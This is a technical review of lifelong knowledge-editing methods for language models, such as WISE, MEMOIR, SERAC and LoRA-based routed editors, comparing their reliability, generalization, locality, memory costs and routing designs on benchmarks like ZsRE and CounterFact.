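If the unedited LLaMA-3-8B scores about 0.31, as DEFER's results suggested, WISE's 0.43 after 15,000 edits is only a little better than no editing.

Fang and colleagues blame drift in the side memory as edits accumulate. That explanation fits the three models whose locality stayed near 1.00, but the router must also have sent many unrelated questions to the side matrix in Qwen2.5-7B and most of them in GPT-OSS-20B.

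The settings may partly explain these results. Fang and colleagues set the margins to the published values of 5, 20 and 10 on every model. Δ(x) depends on how large a model's activations are, so margins that suit LLaMA-2 may be wrong for another model. On GPT-OSS-20B, they also had to attach the side matrix to an attention layer. The results on these two models are therefore better evidence that WISE needs tuning than that its side matrix runs out of capacity.

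### Storage loss and routing loss

A model with a side memory can miss an edit because the stored answer is damaged or because the router sends the prompt elsewhere. To distinguish these causes, Wang and colleagues gave WISE-Retrieve a perfect router, which always picked the side matrix that held the edit.

After 3,000 edits, WISE's average of reliability, generalization and locality was 0.73 with the normal router and 0.82 with a perfect one. Locality was 1.00 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from reliability and generalization. Those two scores alone average about 0.60 with the normal router and 0.73 with the perfect one, compared with 0.95 after a single edit. The perfect router therefore recovers a little over a third of the loss. The rest must come from storage or from edits that training never fitted properly.

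The normal router picked the right matrix about 60% of the time. If the correctly routed prompts score 0.73, as they do with the perfect router, the others must average about 0.40 to give the overall figure of 0.60. The unedited model scores 0.36, so sending a prompt to the wrong side matrix seems to help little.

Wang and colleagues raised the router's accuracy to about 88% by replaying earlier edits while training each new side matrix and adding a penalty when those edits scored highly on the new matrix. The average of reliability and generalization rose by 8.4%, but the editor has to keep old edits for training.

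WISE-Merge has only one side matrix, W′, so it can't pick the wrong one. Its router still has to send edited prompts to W′, and score plots after 1,000 edits show that it did so accurately, including for rephrasings. Most of the drop in reliability to 0.77 must therefore come from W′ itself.

Xu and colleagues measured the forgetting. They scored the first 50 edits right after WISE made them and again after 3,000 edits. Reliability on these 50 fell by an average of 36%, and generalization by 33%.

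Their example of the problem is less convincing. One edit sets "Swan River" as the answer to which body of water is by Smith Mountain Dam. The next sets "Smith River" as the answer to a rewording of the same question. WISE then answers the original question with "Smithan River". The two edits contradict each other, so an editor that generalized perfectly would also lose the older answer.

Training the router also makes the stored edits less reliable. When Wang and colleagues removed the margin loss, reliability after 1,000 edits rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and generalization from 0.72 to 0.79, but locality fell from 1.00 to 0.72. With the loss, the same weights have to produce both the right answers and the scores that identify the edits. Requiring each edited prompt to score at least 20 may force a larger change to W′ than the right answer requires, and larger changes do more damage to other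 edits.

### Why separation protects old knowledge better than edits

WISE can keep perfect locality while losing half its edits because unrelated prompts that stay below the threshold go through the original weights, which editing never changes. Edited prompts go through W′, the trained copy. Every new batch of edits changes W′, and overlapping keys interfere there just as they do in the original matrix.

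Weight editors that protect earlier knowledge can keep more edits than WISE. In tests by Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, AlphaEdit had a reliability of 0.84 after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 0.66 for WISE, but AlphaEdit's locality was only 0.56. After 7,000 edits, AlphaEdit's reliability had fallen to 0.02, while WISE's was 0.59. Keeping the edits in a separate matrix kept the rest of the model working, but it did not stop WISE from forgetting edits.

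Even the locality result depends on ZsRE's easy unrelated questions, nearly all of which scored below 10 on LLaMA-2-7B.

### Is the side matrix full?

Wang and colleagues attribute conflicts to high "knowledge density", meaning too many facts per parameter, which is similar to the idea of saturation. They add that too few facts per parameter can make the matrix overfit. The shards are meant to keep the density between these extremes.

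The best evidence for this account is that reliability improves when edits have more room. After 3,000 edits, WISE-Retrieve with a perfect router scored 0.75 for reliability, while the single merged matrix scored 0.58. The perfect-router score had fallen only slightly, from 0.77 after 2,000 edits. Each added matrix provided space for new edits, and little was lost from the older ones.

However, interference would also produce this result. Once WISE-Retrieve moves on to a new side matrix, later edits no longer change the old one. Adding matrices therefore increases the space for edits and reduces the number of later updates to the matrix that stores each edit, and the comparison can't separate these two effects.

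WISE's best settings suggest that its side matrix was not full. With two shards, masks of 20% worked better than larger ones, although they leave 64% of the matrix unchanged. Larger masks should have helped if the matrix had been short of room. Wang and colleagues conclude from these tests that 20% of the matrix can hold at least 500 edits. After 1,000 edits, the two masks cover about 16,000 parameters per edit, while a one-token answer needs about 15 parameters if each stores one bit.

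W′ should also have more free capacity than the original matrix, W. It begins as a copy of W but doesn't have to preserve W's facts, because the router sends questions about those facts to W.

Stronger evidence comes from Knowledge Decoupling Editing (KDE), which Xu and colleagues built from WISE's design. KDE has one copied matrix of the same size and a similar router, but it restricts each update to directions at right angles to the keys of earlier edits. If D is the change and k is a fully protected key, then Dk = 0, so the matrix's output for k stays the same.

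| Edits to LLaMA-2-7B | WISE reliability | KDE reliability | WISE locality | KDE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

By this measure, one side matrix can hold at least 81% of 5,000 edits, so WISE's matrix was not full when it had lost nearly half of them. When Xu and colleagues removed KDE's restriction on directions, its reliability after 1,000 edits fell from 0.95 to 0.75, about the same as WISE's. KDE also lost less of its first 50 edits. Its reliability on them fell by 11% after 3,000 edits.

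KDE's other change is to drop the router's loss after an early stage of training. At 3,000 edits, this raised reliability from 0.70 to 0.89 and locality from 0.79 to 0.87. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues list the same 0.70 and 0.79 for 2,000 edits, so one of the two edit counts may be wrong.

KDE is limited by the number of dimensions in a key, which is 11,008 in LLaMA-2-7B. It stores an average of nine protected directions for each of the first 1,000 edits, or about 9,000 in total. At that rate, no unprotected direction would remain after about 1,220 edits. KDE continued to learn new facts up to 5,000 edits, so later edits must have added far fewer directions, presumably because their keys lay mostly in directions that were already protected. Such edits can use only the small unprotected part of their keys, which requires larger changes to the weights.

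This shortage is real, but it comes from requiring that old outputs not change at all, and answers can stay correct even if the outputs change slightly. Xu and colleagues themselves expect one matrix to become too small only at tens or hundreds of thousands of edits.

### Later designs

*DKME* by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), another successor to WISE, also aims to prevent edits from damaging one another or the router. It attributes the forgetting to the link between addressing (deciding where a prompt goes) and storage. In WISE the routing score depends on W′, so writing a new fact also changes the routing of old ones. DKME trains a separate representation of facts for routing and clusters its memory into partitions, so that an edit changes only the partition for similar facts. Zheng and colleagues report a better balance between edit success and locality on three data sets, and more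 stable scores as edits accumulate. Their diagnosis agrees with the margin-loss test, in which training the router reduced storage. Partitions should limit interference between clusters, but facts about the same subject may still share a partition.

*REPAIR* (Fang et al., 2025) keeps WISE's copied matrix and adds a check on the error rate. If the rate rises too far, the editor removes the faulty update and then retrains the worst shard on the accumulated errors. In the paper's test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reliability after 1,000 ZsRE edits was 0.59 for REPAIR and 0.49 for WISE. The gain is modest, perhaps because repairing one shard doesn't stop the next update from causing new damage.

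*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) replaces shared storage with a separate module trained for each edit. Its editor chooses a module by the cosine similarity between the new prompt's activation and stored ones. These activations come from a frozen part of the model, so later edits can't change them. Like a codebook, this design protects edits from being overwritten but needs more storage for each one.

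### Added parameters and latency

On LLaMA-2-7B, the merged side matrix adds 0.64% to the model's parameters, regardless of how many edits it holds. Wang and colleagues measured 4% more GPU memory and about 3% more time per query. WISE-Retrieve adds another matrix whenever it fills the current one, and its extra time reached about 7% after 3,000 edits. KDE's merged matrix is the same size, but after 1,000 edits its 9,000 protected directions, which it needs only for editing, take up about 99 million numbers, more than twice as many as the matrix.

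WISE answers queries faster than the codebook editors GRACE and HoReN. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, Fang and colleagues measured 30 milliseconds per query for WISE, less than a third of the time either codebook took. All three made edits at about the same speed on that model, but on SEA-LION-32B, WISE took 17.4 seconds per edit, more than three times as long as either codebook.

An operator can undo all of WISE's edits by deleting the side matrix, which restores the original model exactly. Removing a single edit is much harder than deleting a codebook entry, because that edit's changes are mixed with those of every other edit in the same weights.

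## MEMOIR: a side matrix in which each edit uses a few columns

KDE kept more edits than WISE by writing each one at right angles to earlier keys, but it soon ran short of unprotected directions. MEMOIR (Model Editing with Minimal Overwrite and Informed Retention; Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) protects earlier edits more loosely. Each edit trains only some columns of a side matrix, and the sets of columns differ between edits but partly overlap. In the conference slides, *Lifelong Model Editing with Minimal Overwrite and Informed Retention for LLMs*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain this design with the hypothesis that models forget edits because later edits overwrite the same parameters.

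### An added matrix and a mask

MEMOIR keeps the original matrix W and adds the output of a second matrix, Wₘ, which has the same shape and starts out as all zeros. The layer returns

Wa + Wₘ(m ⊙ a)

Here, a is the vector that enters the layer, called the key in earlier formulas. The mask m is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Where the mask is 0, the matching column of Wₘ adds nothing to the output, so training does not change that column.

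On LLaMA-3-8B, Wₘ has D = 14,336 columns, and each mask selects k = 4,096 of them. That is two-sevenths of the matrix, or about 17 million numbers per edit, so only three edits could use entirely separate columns, and later edits have to share columns with earlier ones.

Sharing matters only where both edits use a column. For a single token, one training step on a new edit changes Wₘ by a column vector multiplied by the row (m ⊙ a)ᵀ. Suppose an earlier edit has mask m′ and activation a′. The step also shifts the earlier edit's output, by this fraction of the shift in the new edit's own output:

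(sum of aⱼa′ⱼ over columns in both masks) / (sum of aⱼ² over columns in m)

If the masks share no columns, the fraction is zero and the earlier edit is safe.

### TopHash on eight features

MEMOIR computes its masks with a procedure called TopHash. It averages the activations over all the tokens of a prompt and then takes three steps:

- **Center.** It subtracts the average activations from 100 unrelated prompts, which removes features that are large for almost any text.
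- **Select.** It marks the k features with the largest remaining values.
- **Permute.** It moves each mark to another position, using one random reordering that stays the same for all prompts.

This example has eight features and k = 3.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average for unrelated prompts | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
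| After centering | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| In the top three | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Position after permuting | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Features 3, 4 and 6 have the largest centered values, and the permutation moves their marks to columns 8, 2 and 5. Without centering, feature 1 would have been among the top three, as it would for most other prompts.

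The permutation moves the marks but leaves the activations in place. The edit therefore trains columns 2, 5 and 8 using the activations at those positions, which average only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The large values at features 4 and 6 determine which columns the edit uses, but they aren't passed to Wₘ.

### Matching a new prompt

MEMOIR stores the mask of every edit. For a new prompt, it computes a mask in the same way and finds the stored mask that shares the most columns with it. The overlap ratio R is the number of shared columns divided by k. If R reaches a threshold, the layer uses the stored mask in place of the prompt's own. If R is lower, the layer leaves out Wₘ and the model gives its original answer. The threshold is 0.6 on LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, and 0.55 on Mistral.

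In the example, suppose the top features of a rephrased question are 4, 6 and 7, which gives it columns 1, 2 and 5. It shares two of its three columns with the edit, so R is 0.67. MEMOIR then switches to the edit's columns, 2, 5 and 8, where training stored the answer. An unrelated question with top features 1, 3 and 8 gets columns 4, 6 and 8. It shares only column 8 with the edit, so R is 0.33 and the side matrix stays off.

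The masks, like GRACE's keys, come from frozen layers, so an edited prompt repeated exactly always matches its own mask, with R = 1. DKME, from Zheng and colleagues, keeps addresses apart from storage for the same reason. If MEMOIR answers a repeated prompt wrongly, the error must therefore come from the contents of Wₘ, unless another edit has the same mask.

MEMOIR uses at most one stored mask per prompt, just as HoReN uses at most one entry. MEMOIR scored only 0.20 on questions that require a further inference from an edit.

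### How much the masks overlap

If two masks were random, each column in the first would have a k/D chance of also being in the second, so the expected overlap ratio would be k/D, or 0.29. On average, they would share k²/D columns, which is 4,096² / 14,336, or about 1,170. With so many columns, the ratio's standard deviation would be only about 0.006, so random masks would practically never reach the threshold of 0.6.

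Masks for real prompts overlap more because activations are correlated. Questions that share a form and common words activate many of the same features, and averaging over all tokens lets those words influence the mask. This correlation also makes matching possible. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the highest overlap for each test prompt and found separate peaks for edited, rephrased and unrelated questions.

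The expected overlap also gives a rough estimate of how much sparse masks reduce interference. In the interference fraction, random masks leave about k²/D terms in the numerator and k in the denominator. If the products aⱼa′ⱼ tend to be positive, masking cuts the fraction to k/D of its original size, or two-sevenths. This systematic interference is the dangerous kind because it adds up linearly over many edits. Products with random signs mostly cancel, leaving a fraction of about 1/√D, or 0.008, with or without masks, so sparsity doesn't reduce this part.

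### Results up to 15,000 edits

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues made ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct one at a time, with 30 training steps per edit. The longest run used almost the whole data set.

| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 7,000 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
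| 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Generalization is 0.07 to 0.09 below reliability in every row after the first. Rephrased questions therefore don't become much harder to match as the store grows, and most of the decline must come from damage to the stored answers.

That damage falls more heavily on old edits, which suggests interference rather than saturation. After 1,000 edits, MEMOIR's reliability was close to 0.90 on the first 100, compared with 0.94 overall. AlphaEdit, the next best at keeping its early edits, had a reliability of 0.71 on the first 100.

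MEMOIR also stores long texts well. After 600 corrections, LLaMA-3's perplexity on the corrected passages was 1.25 with MEMOIR, 3.20 with WISE and 77.3 with GRACE. A perplexity of 1.25 means the model reproduces the new sentences almost word for word. MEMOIR's advantage was smaller when the test text differed more from the edit. After 75 edits to GPT-J, MEMOIR scored 0.38 on the Wikipedia test and WISE scored 0.37.

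*LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores for MEMOIR after 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, with 0.77 for reliability, 0.71 for generalization and 0.80 for locality. Its comparison deserves little weight because its GRACE and WISE scores for Qwen2.5-7B after 10,000 and 50,000 edits from a different data set exactly match those in the MEMOIR paper for LLaMA-3 after 7,000 and 15,000 ZsRE edits.

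### Which parts of MEMOIR matter

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and made 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3 with each version.

| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MEMOIR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| No centering | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| No permutation | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| One random mask per exact prompt | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
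| A new random mask every time | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| No matching to stored masks | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Without matching, every prompt uses its own mask and the side matrix is always on. Reliability doesn't change, because an edited prompt's own mask is the stored one. Matching helps MEMOIR select the right columns for rephrased questions and keeps the side matrix off for unrelated questions.

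When the mask was new and random each time, the paper attributes the low score to the model reading irrelevant columns. But the side matrix probably never turned on, since random masks overlap by only 0.29. That would explain why locality was perfect, and 0.31 would be the unedited model's score, which agrees with the baseline suggested by DEFER's results. With one random mask per exact prompt, a repeated prompt gets the same mask but a rephrasing doesn't, so generalization also stays at 0.31.

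The permutation has a surprisingly large effect, given that it can't affect matching. It reorders all masks in the same way, so any two masks share exactly as many columns after it as before. It also can't spread the edits more evenly over the matrix, since each column just receives the edits that another column would have received, although the paper partly credits it with doing so.

The permutation does change the size of the activations in the shared columns. Without it, two edits share exactly the columns where both prompts have large activations, so the products in the interference fraction are large and mostly positive. With it, the activations in the shared columns are more ordinary, and the products can partly cancel. The paper also gives this explanation, describing the permutation as a way to move updates off the most influential features.

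The result for fixed random masks supports this. Random masks share fewer columns than TopHash masks do, but their reliability was only 0.01 higher. So at 1,000 edits, the extra sharing barely lowers reliability once it no longer falls on the strongest features. The exact benefit of the permutation is less certain, because a second version of this comparison in the appendix gives different reliability figures, 0.68 without the permutation and 0.95 with it.

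If a mask has few columns, the edit has too few parameters to store its answer, and the mask identifies prompts less well. As the number of columns k grows, edits overwrite one another and the masks become harder to tell apart, until at k = D all masks are the same and every prompt matches. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues chose 4,096 columns for LLaMA-3 and Mistral as a compromise. The number of unrelated prompts used for centering matters less, since reliability was 0.93 or 0.94 with 10, 100 or 1,000 of them.

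Research on another kind of memory also suggests that sparse access alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) studies models with a memory layer that reads only a few of its many slots for each token. Ordinary fine-tuning of that layer still caused severe forgetting. The paper proposes updating only the slots that a new text uses much more than a background collection of texts does. It ranks the slots with TF-IDF, a text-search score that is higher for words common in one document and rare elsewhere. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added such memory modules to an existing 0.5-billion-parameter model and report that it learned new facts with minimal forgetting. Like MEMOIR's permutation, these methods steer updates away from parameters that many inputs use.

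### The same amount of room as WISE

MEMOIR's side matrix and the one in WISE both have the shape of one layer's second MLP matrix, which holds 58.7 million numbers in LLaMA-3-8B. MEMOIR edits layer 27, which is also the default in the published LLaMA-2 settings that Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues used for WISE. They reduced WISE's training to 30 steps per edit, the same number as for MEMOIR. Both editors receive one edit at a time and train with random text in front of the prompt.

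WISE starts from a copy of the original matrix W and MEMOIR starts from zeros, but this difference doesn't affect capacity. A trained copy W′ is equivalent to W plus an added matrix W′ − W, because W′a = Wa + (W′ − W)a for any input a.

After 15,000 edits, reliability was 0.87 for MEMOIR and 0.43 for WISE. If the unedited model scores 0.31, MEMOIR closed about 81% of the gap to a perfect score and WISE about 17%. The matrix could hold far more edits than WISE retained, so limited capacity can't explain WISE's losses at this scale.

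It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from MEMOIR's masks. WISE may have needed more training on LLaMA-3, where its reliability after 100 edits was 0.62, compared with 0.90 on LLaMA-2. The LLaMA-2 comparison avoids this problem because both editors trained for 70 steps. After 1,000 edits on LLaMA-2, reliability was 0.95 for MEMOIR and 0.77 for WISE. Wang and colleagues measured 0.84 for WISE without its margin loss, so that loss accounts for part of the gap. The remaining 0.11 probably comes mostly from how the two editors allocate and merge their updates.

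Crowding could explain part of MEMOIR's slow decline. The matrix can store arbitrary values exactly for at most 14,336 prompts, one per column, and 15,000 edits exceed that limit. Reliability fell by 0.02 between 1,000 and 7,000 edits and by 0.05 over the next 8,000. But the matrix still has about 3,900 numbers per edit, and even at one bit per number, a one-token answer needs fewer than 20 of them. Training all 15,000 edits jointly, with the same masks, would show how much of the decline comes from making them in sequence. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues do not report this test. They suggest that editing only one layer may become a limitation over longer runs and propose extending the method to several layers.

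### The growing list of masks

Wₘ stays the same size however many edits it holds, but the list of masks grows with each one. A mask needs one bit per column, which comes to 1,792 bytes on LLaMA-3. The masks for 15,000 edits take up about 27 megabytes, compared with 117 megabytes for Wₘ at 16 bits per number. They would reach the size of Wₘ at about 65,500 edits. An entry in HoReN's codebook, with a full-length key and a value, takes about 20 times as much space as a mask.

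As with a codebook, a longer list means more comparisons per query and more chances of a false match. Locality fell only to 0.98 after 15,000 edits, but that figure probably undercounts false matches, because 68% of the unrelated answers stayed the same even with the side matrix on for every prompt.

Editing is fairly slow. On one A100 graphics processor, 1,000 ZsRE edits took about three hours on LLaMA-3, or 11 seconds each.

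The list of masks gives an operator some control over individual edits, which WISE lacks. Deleting a mask should switch off its edit, because the edit's prompt would then match no mask and get the original answer. This would fail if a similar edit's mask were close enough to match instead. The deleted edit's changes would remain in Wₘ, in columns that other edits still use.

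## Routed adapters: SERAC, MELO and later LoRA editors

A codebook entry corrects the model with a single vector. Other side-memory editors store more, either the text of each correction or a small trained adapter, and a router selects the stored text or adapter to use for each prompt. In editors that use adapters, each edit can have its own adapter or share one with other edits.

### SERAC: stored text and a second model

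Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced SERAC, an early editor of this kind. It has three parts:

- a list of the edits as plain text
- a scope classifier, which estimates the probability that a new prompt falls within the scope of each edit
- a small second language model, called the counterfactual model

If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the second model reads the prompt together with that edit and answers. Otherwise the original model answers. A new edit only adds a line to the list, so edits made one at a time give the same system as edits made together. Before any editing, both added networks need training on example edits, each with prompts inside and outside its scope.

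Mitchell and colleagues edited the 770-million-parameter T5-large and used the 60-million-parameter T5-small as the second model. After 10 ZsRE edits, SERAC answered 98.6% of rephrased questions correctly and changed 0.9% of unrelated answers. It scored 91.3% on a harder test that added questions whose answers follow from the edit but differ from the edited answer, such as true-or-false questions. A lookup table that matched activations scored 51.5% on the harder test because it could return only the stored answer.

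The small model limits how far an edit can generalize, because it answers in-scope prompts without the original model. Suppose an edit names a company's new head and a user asks where that person was born. The edit doesn't contain the birthplace, and a model with 60 million parameters is less likely to know it than the original model.

SERAC's own tests hardly measure this limit, because their answers follow from the edit's text. On the hard in-scope questions, the small model was right 98.7% of the time when given the correct edit, but the classifier recognized only 85.5% of these questions as in scope. T5-large, despite being larger, scored only 27.8% with the retrieved edit in its prompt, probably because it hadn't been trained to use such text. When the classifier wrongly matches an out-of-scope question to an edit, the small model nearly always gives a wrong answer. It answered only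 12% of the easy out-of-scope questions correctly and 4% of the hard ones.

Each edit takes up about 3 kilobytes. The two added networks increased memory use on T5-large from 2.96 to 3.47 gigabytes, and this increase doesn't depend on the number of edits.

### What DEFER changes

Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted to compare GRACE with SERAC, but in their setting edits arrive one at a time, without a set of training examples. They therefore built DEFER as a substitute. At one layer of the model, a one-layer network decides whether to keep the usual output, and another computes a replacement. Both continue training on each new edit. All edits share the networks' parameters, which total 525,312 on T5, and DEFER keeps no list of edits.

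DEFER omits the part of SERAC that protects old edits. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, T5 scored 0.31 on the edits and 0.72 on its original test questions, the same as before editing. On the court opinions, DEFER lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.41 on the edited cases and from 0.99 to 0.33 on the original test set.

These failures are not evidence against SERAC, but SERAC and DEFER are easy to confuse. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for SERAC that are identical to DEFER's on all three of GRACE's original tasks.

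### Low-rank adapters

Most later editors of this kind use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method for training a small change to a frozen matrix. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training updates only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until training begins.

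A rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) parameters. For the second MLP matrix in LLaMA-3-8B, d is 4,096 and k is 14,336. A full copy of that matrix has 58.7 million parameters, while a rank-8 adapter has 147,456, or 0.25% as many.

At rank 1 the adapter has 18,432 numbers, the same as a HoReN entry with a full-length key, and works similarly. A is a single row that measures how far the input points in one direction, and B is a single column that the layer adds in proportion. But the adapter has no threshold of its own, so a router has to switch it off for unrelated prompts.

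### Shared blocks in MELO and ELDER

MELO, a 2023 editor, groups edits into clusters of similar activations and gives each cluster its own low-rank blocks. For each prompt, it uses the blocks of the cluster with the nearest center. According to Luo and colleagues, the centers move as new edits arrive, which can separate an old edit from the blocks that store it.

Suppose activations lie on a line and a cluster accepts edits within a distance of 2 from its center, which is the average of its members. Edits at 0, 1.6 and 2.6 join one cluster, whose center moves from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1.4. A fourth edit at −1.2 is too far from that center and starts a second cluster. The first edit's prompt is still at 0, but it is now 1.4 from its own cluster's center and only 1.2 from the new one. An exact repeat of that prompt therefore gets the wrong blocks, which can't happen in GRACE unless two keys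 coincide.

Luo and colleagues looked for this effect on the court opinions. They varied MELO's cluster radius, which changed how often the centers moved, and counted how often a prompt retrieved blocks other than the ones that stored its edit. When the centers moved more often, there were more of these mismatches, and accuracy was lower on both edited and unedited cases. The radius also changes how many edits share each block, so some of the lost accuracy may come from edits overwriting one another inside a block.

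ELDER shares its adapters more widely, so no edit has one to itself. For each input, a small trained network scores a fixed set of adapters and combines the few with the highest scores. Training on a new edit can therefore change adapters that older edits depend on. It can also change the scores, and with them the mixture used for an old prompt.

### SoLA: one frozen adapter for each edit

Luo and colleagues' own editor, SoLA, appeared in March 2026 and avoids both problems by never changing an edit after making it. For each edit, it trains a new rank-4 adapter on several layers, stores the activation of the prompt's last token as a key, and then freezes the adapter and the key.

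For each prompt, the first edited layer finds the nearest key. If the distance is below 0.01, SoLA switches on that key's adapter in all the edited layers. Otherwise every layer runs unchanged. This is essentially GRACE's lookup with a fixed radius and an adapter in place of the value vector.

Luo and colleagues repeated GRACE's three original experiments. Two column headings in their main results table seem to be swapped, since GRACE's scores appear in the opposite order from the original paper. This report uses the original order.

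| Editor | Court opinions, edits (accuracy) | Court opinions, original test set (accuracy) | ZsRE on T5, edits (F1) | Biographies on GPT2-XL, edits (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 7.14 |
| ELDER | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5.87 |
| MELO | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| SoLA | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Editors that share less across edits retain more, but the differences on ZsRE are tiny. The gap is largest on the biographies, where each answer is a full sentence. There, a single GRACE vector and ELDER's shared adapters both did much worse than separate adapters or clusters.

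These scores don't show how well SoLA handles rephrased prompts. If it measures distance as GRACE does, its threshold of 0.01 is a fiftieth of the starting radius that GRACE used for ZsRE on T5, and few rewordings would fall inside it. Luo and colleagues plot the activations of five questions and their rewordings, and each pair lies close together, but the plot shows only relative positions, so it can't show whether the distances are below the threshold.

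More parameters per edit did not always help. On the court opinions, final accuracy on the edits was 0.84 at rank 1, 0.95 at rank 4 and 0.71 at rank 10. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. But at rank 10 every edit worked when SoLA first made it, and neither the adapter nor its key changed afterward, so the same input should still have worked in the final test. The failed cases may have matched another edit's key, or the final test may have included opinions with no adapter of their own.

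SoLA also uses more memory than the 0.08 million parameters reported in its paper, which counts only the adapter in training. At that size, 1,000 adapters would contain 80 million parameters, nearly three-quarters as many as BERT.

### LadderEdit: storing each adapter at the lowest rank that works

LadderEdit, an editor from Yu and colleagues, saves storage by compressing each adapter after training. It starts with a rank-8 adapter that covers many of the model's matrices. On LLaMA-3-8B, this adapter has 5.05 million parameters and takes up about 10 megabytes. Ten thousand of them take up 100.93 gigabytes, roughly six times the size of the model.

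LadderEdit uses singular value decomposition, which splits the change BA into eight rank-1 pieces ordered by size. Keeping the first r pieces gives the closest possible rank-r version, which Yu and colleagues call a sketch. The editor chooses r in three steps:

- **Predict.** It measures how much of the change each rank would leave out and divides this by the margin with which the full adapter passes its tests. It then picks the lowest rank for which the result is below a threshold.
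- **Test.** It tries this sketch on the edited prompt, some rewordings and some unrelated prompts.
- **Promote.** If the sketch fails, it adds one piece at a time until the sketch passes or reaches rank 8.

The prediction saves time. LadderEdit needed an average of 1.21 tests per edit, compared with 8 for trying every rank.

Among 2,000 edits, a rank-1 sketch was enough for 81% on ZsRE and 76% on CounterFact, although it typically contains only about 55% of the full adapter's change by squared size. For an edit naming Spartak Myjava as a player's team, the model answered "FC Spartak Mytishchi" at rank 1 and gave the right club at rank 2. In about 4% of ZsRE cases, the sketch passed when the full adapter failed, perhaps because compression had removed details overfitted to the original wording.

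Yu and colleagues also compared sketches with a simpler way to save memory, keeping some adapters whole and deleting the rest. They used 512 ZsRE edits and a combined score for edit success, generalization and locality.

| Storage policy | Memory, as a share of full storage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep about 91 full adapters, delete the rest | 0.178 | 0.420 |
| Keep a rank-1 sketch of every edit | 0.124 | 0.765 |
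| Mix ranks without testing each edit | 0.179 | 0.796 |
| LadderEdit | 0.179 | 0.866 |

Most of the gain comes from storing something for every edit. Choosing the rank by testing adds another 0.07 over the untested mixture while using the same amount of memory.

For 10,000 edits on LLaMA-3-8B, LadderEdit needs 19.44 gigabytes, or about 1.9 megabytes per edit. That is 5.2 times less than full storage but still more than the model itself. Yu and colleagues report that the saving grows to about 12 times at 50,000 edits, but their design keeps at least one of each edit's eight pieces, so the saving can't exceed a factor of eight.

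The comparison with other editors is less useful. After 2,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, reliability was 0.94 for LadderEdit and for full adapters, 0.55 for MELO and 0.49 for ELDER. But Yu and colleagues specified which edit each test prompt belonged to for LadderEdit, while MELO and ELDER had to identify it. When LadderEdit used a text search model to find the edit, its average score after 1,000 edits fell from 0.95 to between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the model. The paper's duplicated baseline scores are another reason for caution. It also lists MELO's storage as 100.93 gigabytes, as if MELO's edits shared no blocks.

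LadderEdit needs more information about each edit than GRACE or SoLA, because its tests use rewordings and unrelated prompts. Its average score on 2,000 edits was 0.94 when the test prompts covered 87% of the relevant meanings and 0.84 when they covered 38%.

### The best router depends on the benchmark

A stored adapter only helps if the router selects it. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, compared several routers in an editor called RRDA. Like SERAC, RRDA stores edits as text. The router adds either one stored edit or nothing to the prompt. If it adds an edit, the original model answers with a LoRA adapter that favors new answers; otherwise, it uses a second adapter that favors the original answers.

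All edits share these two adapters, but the retrieved text contains most of the facts. Zhang and Huang made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted a prompt as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the competing one. The unedited model scored 41.4%. The adapters alone raised this to 42.8%, the text alone to 78.6%, and both together to 81.8%. Unlike T5-large in the SERAC tests, this model could use retrieved text without further training.

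The routers had to retrieve the right edit for some prompts and no edit for others.

| Benchmark | Router | Correct decisions overall | Unrelated prompts correctly left without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Same subject name | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| | Small network comparing words | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| | Similar meaning | 0.76 | 0.49 |
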